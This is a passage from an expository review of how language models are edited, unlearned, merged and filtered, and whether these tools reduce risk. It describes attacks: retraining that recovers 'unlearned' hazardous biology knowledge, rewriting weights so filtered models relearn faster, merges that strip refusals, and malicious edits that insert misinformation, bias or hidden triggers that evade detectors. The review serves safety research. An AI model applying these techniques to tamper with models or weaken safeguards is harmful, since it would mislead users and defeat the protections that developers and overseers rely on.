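Compression also made unlearning harder. When RMU and GPTQ were applied in the better order, the model correctly answered about 27% of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, compared with about 45% in the worse order. Guessing would get 25%. A developer who tested the model after unlearning but before compression could therefore release one that answers many more of these questions correctly than it did in the test, or many fewer, depending on the methods used.

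Editing and unlearning combined well when the unlearning method was RMU. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the edits concerned ordinary facts, while the unlearning concerned weapons and hacking. That separation made this a fairly easy case, and we don't yet know whether an edit would survive the removal of closely related knowledge.

General benchmarks did not detect most of these conflicts. Swapping the order of MEMIT and Wanda made no measurable difference to MMLU, the broad knowledge test, but changed edit success by 24 percentage points. Developers can find the conflicts only by rerunning the tests for every earlier fix after each new one. Results on two other models of similar size were broadly the same, except that the interaction between editing and compression varied from model to model.

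Merging can also disturb an edit. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) fine-tunes new facts into a model, then uses merging to recover the general abilities the fine-tuning damaged. Merging lowered editing accuracy by only about 5%, but the recovery was uneven. The merged model scored 68.4 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, compared with 79.6 for the original model, but it scored slightly above the original on a conversational question-answering test.

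### Using several edits in one answer

Two edits can each succeed but fail to work together. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a set of edits has a larger scope than the individual edits put together, because edits can jointly imply answers that none of them implies alone. Suppose one false edit makes Louis XV a follower of Christian Science and another makes Ibn Saud its founder. The model should then answer "Ibn Saud" when asked who founded Louis XV's religion, but testing each edit separately would not include that question.

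*A³E* (Piao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies questions whose answers combine several edits. If one edit tells a model that COVID-19 causes fever and another that it causes loss of taste, the model should give both when asked about the symptoms. The paper finds that existing editors have three recurring problems with such questions, one of which is losing knowledge. Its editor draws on what the model already knows while training each edit, and adapts how it merges the edits to the question. The paper reports that this improves composability by at least 22.45% without making single edits worse. That figure compares A³E with other editors and doesn't measure how often a user would get a complete answer.

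Absolute scores are available for a related problem, and they are low. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with whole passages of text instead of single statements, as an operator might do with a press release. They then tested seven editing methods in two ways:

- Decomposition: after learning a passage with five facts, can the model answer a question about one of them? The best method scored 53, and did so largely by repeating the whole passage.
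- Composition: after learning two to four related passages, can the model chain their facts? The best method scored 32.

In the Louis XV example, an edited model used neither edit and wrote about French Catholicism. This test is harder than the one in which Ye and colleagues found that models could reason from a single edit in chat, because all the facts the model must connect are new. In their test, the model had to connect one new fact with knowledge it already had.

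Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which trains the model to reproduce the passage but not to use its facts. They instead use two copies of the model, a teacher with the passage in its prompt and a student without it. The student writes answers, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. At first, the student tends to drift off topic, which leaves the teacher little to correct. The teacher therefore writes the next token whenever it is confident and the two copies disagree strongly. This improved results for four models and two editing methods.

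The best editing method may also depend on the model's size. *CompKe* (2025) tested editing methods on complex questions with five language models, and most of the methods did only modestly well. Methods that change weights tended to work better on small models, while methods that store edits outside the model worked better on large ones, which reason better.

### Does safety survive merging?

Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a model that refuses dangerous requests with one that doesn't can produce a model that also fails to refuse them. To prevent this, they generated examples of safe behaviour and used them, along with examples of the other skills, to tune how much each model contributes, so that safety is one of the skills the merge is meant to preserve.

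Two safety-trained models can also merge badly. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four standard methods.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
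|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP (averaging along an arc) | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge preserved refusal but lost grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in size between the two task vectors, since the refusal vector was about four times as large as the grading vector in every layer. They had trained the refusal model on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. Opposing directions can't explain the loss, because the two vectors were almost exactly perpendicular.

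Retraining the refusal model on only 9,000 examples changed the balance between the two skills. DARE with TIES now gave 20.0% correct grades but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, and the other three methods still gave at most 10.5% correct grades. The amount of training data therefore matters, but equalizing it didn't produce a merged model with both skills.

This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that refusal overwrites the recognition of harm. Every merged model scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four grades. The original model, which had no training on the grading format, scored 0.3%. The merged models may therefore have refused or replied in some other form instead of giving a grade, and they might still distinguish mild harm from severe harm internally. The experiment also covers only one small model and one pair of skills, and Choudhary and colleagues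 didn't try unequal weights.

Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning, and reports less loss of safety and better performance on the new task, without extra safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) adds the weight changes from safety training to Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance. These models became substantially safer and lost little or none of their specialist ability.

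*AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far a merge may drift from a safety-trained model. Its examples show why a simple refusal test can miss problems. On some harmful prompts, ordinary merges gave borderline replies that toxicity classifiers did not flag, although other measures detected a shift away from safe behaviour. AlignMerge stayed closer to the safety-trained model, but without that model's blanket refusals on topics such as protests.

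The results differ because the models being merged differ. A merged model's safety tends to move towards that of the model mixed in. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this by merging each of two instruction-trained models with its base model, which had no safety training. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the base models' level of 43–60%, but scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

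The paper argues that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because interpolating between two models can produce one that is worse than both, as the loss barriers between independently trained networks show. The measurements support the claim for two models and two benchmarks, and a developer would have to repeat them for any other merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* lists preserving safety as an open problem in medicine, where a merged model also has to stay accurate and express the right amount of doubt.

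### How projects reuse models in practice

Most developers who combine models download several and write code to connect them, rather than editing or merging weights. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 open-source GitHub projects that rely on pre-trained models for their main function, and found that 52.6% used several models. Some of these models were interchangeable, while others did different jobs in the same system.

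In half of the projects, models interacted with other models. Yasmin and colleagues found four kinds of interaction:

- One model passes its internal features to another.
- One model's output guides another.
- One model evaluates another's output.
- One model refines what another has produced.

The first and last are chains, so every model in them has to work. In evaluation, one model checks another, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

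Ordinary software projects list their dependencies and version numbers in one file, and a package manager installs exactly those versions. Yasmin and colleagues found that projects scatter this information for models across code, configuration files and documentation. Only 21.2% documented their models outside the code, and few controlled versions carefully. A typical line of code loads "bert-base-multilingual-cased" without specifying a version. If the publisher replaces the weights under that name, the project may download the new ones and run without an error, even though some answers have changed.

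Most projects also adapted the models they downloaded, for example by adding a new output layer or changing the architecture. An adapted model can depend on details of the original that its publisher never promised to keep. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so the maintainer has to test the whole system after an update. The study documents these practices but doesn't measure how often they cause failures.

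### What a guarantee would need

To guarantee that a composed system works, an engineer needs a contract for each part and a proof that the contracts fit together. A contract has two halves: what the part requires of its input, and what it promises about its output if the input meets that requirement. For a translation model followed by a medical classifier, the contracts might be:

1. Given a Welsh sentence of up to 50 words, the translator returns an English sentence with the same meaning.
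2. Given an English sentence that describes symptoms, the classifier returns the right level of urgency.

The contracts fit if every output allowed by the translator's contract is a valid input under the classifier's. Here they don't quite fit, because a Welsh sentence might not describe symptoms. The engineer would have to narrow the translator's contract or widen the classifier's.

Contracts can allow for some failures. If each of three parts violates its contract on at most 5% of the inputs it receives, the chain fails at most 15% of the time, however the failures are correlated. But the 5% limit has to hold for the inputs each part receives inside the system, and a benchmark score is an average over different inputs. A classifier that is right on 95% of sentences written by doctors may do worse on sentences produced by a translation model.

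Contracts for changes to weights are harder to combine, because the changes act on the same numbers. In the two-number layer used earlier to explain ROME, the edit's contract was to map (1, 1) to (1, 3), but the edit also changed the output for (0, 1). Suppose a second ROME edit repairs that side effect by mapping (0, 1) back to (0, 1). The matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0.4, 1]], which meets the second contract but violates the first, because it maps (1, 1) to (1, 1.4) instead of (1, 3).

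The matrix [[1, 0], [2, 1]] satisfies both contracts, but no matrix could also satisfy a third that requires the output for (1, 0) to stay unchanged. An engineer could find this conflict by calculation because each contract here concerns one layer and one exact input. Contracts about a language model's responses to users have no such simple form.

AlphaEdit's updates leave a layer's output unchanged for a chosen set of keys, and later edits of the same kind to that layer also preserve those outputs. But a change to an earlier layer can alter the keys that reach the edited layer, and AlphaEdit does not guarantee the outputs for altered keys.

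### Proofs built from an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tries to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a whole trained model. The models are transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, and their task is to pick out the largest number in a short list.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list and count the right answers. If each number can take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers, which a computer can check. There are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers. The computation this proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the input.

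Understanding the model can shorten the proof. If researchers can show from the weights that the attention layer always favours larger numbers by a certain margin, one calculation can cover many lists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. Researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof, so the proofs also measure how good an explanation is. A poor explanation can still produce a valid proof, but the guaranteed accuracy may be too low to be useful.

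The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. These leftovers have no pattern that the proof can use, so it has to allow for the worst case from each one. Suppose ten leftovers can each shift the model's score for an answer by up to 0.1. In the worst case, they all shift it in the same direction, for a total of 1. If their directions are random, the total is usually around 0.3. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will usually get it right, but the proof can't guarantee it. Larger models have more components and so more leftovers to add up.

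*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might extend to larger models, but they would depend on assumptions about how the leftover errors combine, and an estimate that wrongly assumed independence would miss shared failures. The existing proofs also cover complete models, each on one task with a known set of inputs. To certify a system built from parts, researchers would need a similar proof for each part, covering every input the other parts might send it.

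## Do editing and debugging tools reduce the risk to society?

Editing and debugging tools can lower the risk from a model while its developer controls the weights, but they protect much less once anyone can download it. Most methods for removing dangerous knowledge after training have only hidden it, and modest retraining brings it back. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better, though researchers disagree about how much. The same tools also let people alter a model to mislead its users, and current detectors tend to miss edits made by unfamiliar methods.

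### The case that they lower the risk

If a medical assistant recommends an unsafe dose, retraining it could take weeks, but an edit takes seconds or minutes. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing ten facts in LLaMA-7B takes under 7 seconds with MEND, once someone has trained its editor, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. Even an imperfect fix could protect patients while engineers work on a better one.

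Editing and debugging tools help only with copies that the operator controls. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model after its weights become public. A repair to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) reaches only the people who install the new version.

Removing dangerous knowledge before release would protect open-weight models too, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still contains the answers, and a jailbreak may get them out. Developers could also use removal in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier proposals to base such arguments on tampering tests. If many different attempts to bring out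 a dangerous ability fail, the model probably lacks it.

Debugging might also reveal hidden faults before a model reaches the public. The auditing experiments described earlier give some support for this, although prompting tools found more of the planted faults than tools that examined the models' internals.

### The case that they raise it

A tool that changes a model's output works equally well for someone who wants that output to be false. Most useful technology can also be misused, so how much this matters depends on how much harm the tools add and how easily others can detect that harm.

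A failed repair can also be worse than no repair, because people act on it. Suppose a company tries to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, sees the model's test score fall to the level of guessing, and decides it can safely publish the weights. If the knowledge is only hidden, the repair has led the company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

Even well-meant edits can make a model less safe. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that a few dozen edits can weaken an aligned model's safety, as measured on ToxiGen and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Merging can also weaken safety, as in the experiments where a merged model stopped refusing dangerous requests.

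The most speculative objection is that these tools spread capable systems faster by making them cheaper to build. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, and adapters and merging let small groups specialise such models without paying for pre-training. But in the experiments described earlier, merging models found online brought only small gains, and training experts separately saved little computation. Publishing the weights of a capable model probably spreads its abilities far more than any tool for recombining weights does.

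### Removed or only hidden?

The claim that developers can remove dangerous knowledge is the most important of these to test, because it is the one that would make an open release safe. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out what removal would mean. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the answer been 1949. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the unlearned weights *U(θ)* is zero:

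*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*

It isn't practical to measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an attack instead:

1. Collect facts that give no help in guessing one another, and unlearn them all.
2. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
3. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to facts about which sports athletes play. If the model can once again answer questions about the remaining facts, the information must have stayed in the weights.

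They tried this on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test. The questions covered the dates of historical events, general knowledge, and hazardous subjects from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tested three unlearning methods, among them RMU and gradient difference, at strengths that reduced the model's other knowledge by no more than 5%. The result was a recovery rate:

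*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

If the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model scores 66%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the recovery rate in this example would be about 33% even if unlearning removed the knowledge completely. For facts learned during pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

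The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, probably close to the rate after complete removal. Researchers who add facts to a model shortly before removing them may therefore overestimate how well a method works. The same caution applies to LACUNA, which also added its facts late in training.

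The attack can prove that information is still in the model, but not that it has been removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test. The test also works only with facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same weakness after retraining unlearned versions of four models with identical budgets. On three of the models, retraining restored the most knowledge where the unlearning method had looked best beforehand. On Zephyr-7B, RMU and a method called RSV had reduced accuracy on questions about the unwanted knowledge almost to chance, and retraining raised it by about 28 and 27 percentage points, respectively. Such a rise doesn't always mean that hidden knowledge has returned, though. In one case, unlearning had badly damaged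 the model in general, and retraining repaired some of that damage.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks unrelated to the removed subject can accidentally undo the unlearning. The paper adds that researchers still poorly understand why unlearned models regain the removed knowledge so easily.

Standard benchmarks would often miss the difference between hiding information and removing it. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) point out in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that these benchmarks don't test whether the information can be forced out, or whether the model can still answer harmless questions close to the removed subject. Their extended benchmark, WMDP++, tests both.

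### Keeping the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model that never learned something would be harder to retrain than one that had unlearned it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for blocklisted terms. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put some back. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

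O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The original questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these tests and about as well on unrelated subjects.

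The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. This difference matters because customers often fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

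10,000 steps is not much protection in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. Building the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take even more expertise. No one knows how much of this text an attacker would need.

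Filtering also fails when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but even combined, they failed when a model was both retrained and given such documents. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, which limits how much help the model provides.

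A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to control access. It could filter sensitive biology documents out of the training data, keep them in a separate database, and let the model use that database only for requests from trusted researchers. The model would then be useful to a vaccine laboratory without giving every user the same knowledge.

None of this extends easily to unwanted behaviour. Models trained without toxic text don't consistently resist attacks better than ordinary models do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering training data can limit what a model knows about pathogens but can't replace debugging for faults such as deception or sycophancy.

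### A challenge to the filtering result

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how much protection filtering gives. Two sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to training, so the information in a model doesn't determine how quickly it can learn something. They construct a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the right answers but that learns to give them in a single training step. Even a method that met Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal could leave a model that relearns quickly.

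They then rewrote the weights of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published. This left each model's answers unchanged but altered the effect of further training. The table gives average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after 293 training steps.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
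| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering once the form of the weights is taken into account. The first column fits that conclusion, but an attacker who wants to recover knowledge cares more about new questions. On those, the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by almost 15 points before it was rewritten and by 6 points afterwards. With only three runs of each experiment, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because only the filtered model was changed to learn faster, whereas an attacker could presumably speed up both.

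If the questions came from the full WMDP set, some of the apparent recovery might also be better test-taking. A model could score about 46% on that set by learning to pick the longest answer, and the ordinary filtered model scored roughly that on new questions. The experiment still weakens the case for filtering, since it shows that a low-compute change to the weights can greatly alter how durable a safeguard looks.

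### Suppressing knowledge as the model learns

Filtering removes examples of the unwanted subject but doesn't train the model to do badly on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did both. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

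To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
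|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression increased the fine-tuning required by a factor of about 20. The advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. Suppression barely affected general text prediction, but it reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

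The protection is still small relative to the model's original training. By this measure, an attacker could undo the suppression with only about 0.01% as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the largest model. On medical questions rather than medical papers, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

The measured durability of filtering alone also depends heavily on the test. Filtering withstood 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments but only 0.10 million in these. The results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about hazardous biology, while these experiments measured when a much smaller model would predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A claim that a safeguard lasts for a certain number of tokens means little without the attack and the level of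 recovery that counts as failure.

Filtering has a similar role in biological models, which work with proteins instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at tasks involving such proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper still calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists data curation, tamper resistance and realistic tampering tests among the problems that still need work.

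### Edits made to mislead

Youssef and colleagues argue that the qualities that make editing useful to a maintainer also make it attractive to an attacker. It needs little computing power and very little data, and it can leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. In experiments, researchers have used edits to insert misinformation or bias, weaken a model's refusals, and create hidden triggers. Youssef and colleagues describe someone who publishes a model as an improved tool for summarising news. The model might summarise well but also contain edits that favour a political view. The sites that host models don't check whether the published weights came from the training that the publisher describes.

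They also answer three objections. One is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. They reply that later versions of the methods have fixed many of the side effects. The evidence on long sequences of edits supports a better reply. Many methods fail after hundreds of edits, which a maintainer may need over a model's lifetime, but an attacker may need only one. Ye and colleagues found that a single ROME edit carries through to the model's reasoning in ordinary chat more than half the time, so a malicious edit should do so as well.

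Another objection is that most people use models such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders can't change. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often run open models themselves, and that their work reaches many people who never use those models. Employees of a company that runs a closed model might also alter its weights.

Finally, critics say that editing adds no new kind of risk because unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. The reply is that many detectors rely on broad patterns, which a targeted edit might not produce. This reply is less convincing because Youssef and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inserting one gender-biased sentence increased bias in most other categories, which a broad test could catch.

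*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of malicious edits more systematically, covering misinformation, bias and unsafe answers. The table shows results for false facts inserted into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns come from simple questions. The last gives the share of multi-hop questions on which the model reached the false conclusion, before and after the edit.

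| Method | False answer after editing | Unrelated answers kept | False conclusion in multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 36.8% | 15.0% → 16.1% |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 60.3% | 64.1% | 13.8% → 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 100% | 13.3% → 47.9% |

The unedited model already scored about 22% on the simple false answers, which suggests that the scoring gives some credit for partial matches, but the edits still clearly worked on direct questions. They carried over poorly to questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the same weaknesses in editing limit both attackers and honest users.

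Mao and colleagues stress that such edits are hard to notice. After five misinformation edits with ROME, scores fell by 1.1 points on each of two general knowledge tests and by 1.3 points on a test of logical inference. Someone who ran only these benchmarks would see little wrong. But ROME preserved fewer than half of the unrelated answers in the table, so comparing the edited model with the original would reveal a change. WISE preserved those answers, but it adds a matrix that someone examining the model's files should be able to find.

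The paper also reports that GPT-4 and other advanced models were highly vulnerable. But the GPT-4 experiments only put false information in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights, so they don't show that anyone could edit GPT-4 itself. With the most effective prompting method, GPT-4 reached the false conclusion in 69.5% of multi-hop questions. This is a real danger if an attacker controls the documents that a model retrieves, although retrieval depends on models accepting the information they receive.

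### How well edits can be detected and undone

Edits leave traces in a model's activity that a detector can use. Researchers have trained simple classifiers on hidden states and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. In Mao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, these classifiers were accurate for edits made by ROME and MEMIT. They could also detect facts inserted through the prompt from the output probabilities alone.

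The accuracy of classifiers that detect edits depends on knowing what to look for. Each classifier needs examples of edits made by a particular method, and Mao and colleagues found that it doesn't work well on edits made by other methods. Youssef and colleagues describe the same problem with methods that train a separate network to make the edits. The user also has to choose which facts to test. A newspaper might check what a model says about the main candidates in an election and miss an altered statement about a local official.

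A malicious edit can be hard to find even by comparing the altered model with its original. A small edit changes only a few layers, but a publisher who also fine-tunes the model can change many weights for legitimate reasons, and the malicious change would then be one difference among many. Youssef and colleagues would like methods that identify edited facts from the weights alone, which would require the kind of understanding that debugging researchers are trying to provide.

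Undoing an edit is even harder. If the false information is in the prompt, further prompting can sometimes recover the original answer, but the results are unstable. Mao and colleagues say that changes to the weights are difficult to reverse without the original model. For anyone who still has a trusted copy, replacing the altered model is simpler than repairing it.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that sites hosting shared models could verify that a model came from the training its publisher describes, or give a badge to publishers who declare their edits. Verification would be more useful, because a malicious publisher has no reason to make an honest declaration. They also propose models that lose their general abilities if someone edits them without a private key, but they expect these to be hard to build.

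### What developers do in practice

Developers of the most capable models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model. If a company keeps the weights private, it can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse, and withdraw access. O'Brien and colleagues report that several companies have also mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data. As of August 2025, none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the results, so outsiders couldn't compare these efforts with the experiments on filtered models.

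After security incidents between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, containment and monitoring, and OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. These measures are useful in an emergency because they don't require knowing which internal mechanism caused a fault, and finding it may take months or never succeed. But a pause doesn't fix the fault. To resume, the company has to retrain the model, repair it, or rely on containment to prevent the same behaviour from doing harm.

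Editing and debugging can make only a limited contribution to safety for now. The automated repairs described earlier needed a benchmark for each fault, and a new kind of incident has no benchmark yet. Engineers can still contain the model, but they may have no reliable way to tell whether a repair has removed the cause or only the behaviour they saw.

### Who answers for an altered model?

If one company publishes a model and another alters it, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed an indicative test under which someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

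Many changes that affect safety fall far below that level. The retraining attack on the filtered models used about 0.06% as much text as their original training. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the text, so an attack would have to be about 600 times as large to reach one third of the original computation. A ROME edit needs far less computation than that attack, and averaging two existing models involves no new training.

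A threshold based on computation is fairly easy to check, and it spares the thousands of people who make small, harmless adaptations from duties designed for large developers. But the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't measure the effect of the change. One edit can insert a false medical claim, and one merge can remove a model's refusals, while a much larger round of fine-tuning on poetry may do neither.

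Other rules on fraud, product safety or computer misuse may still apply to a harmful alteration that falls below the threshold. But the person who made the change may have no duty under this test to document it or to repeat the original developer's safety checks. Youssef and colleagues found that most AI regulations focus on risks from a model's training and data. The AI Act is a partial exception, because it recognises the danger of malicious alterations and requires measures to prevent them. Someone who downloads an altered model may still have no record of what changed, and current detection methods can't reliably identify the changes.
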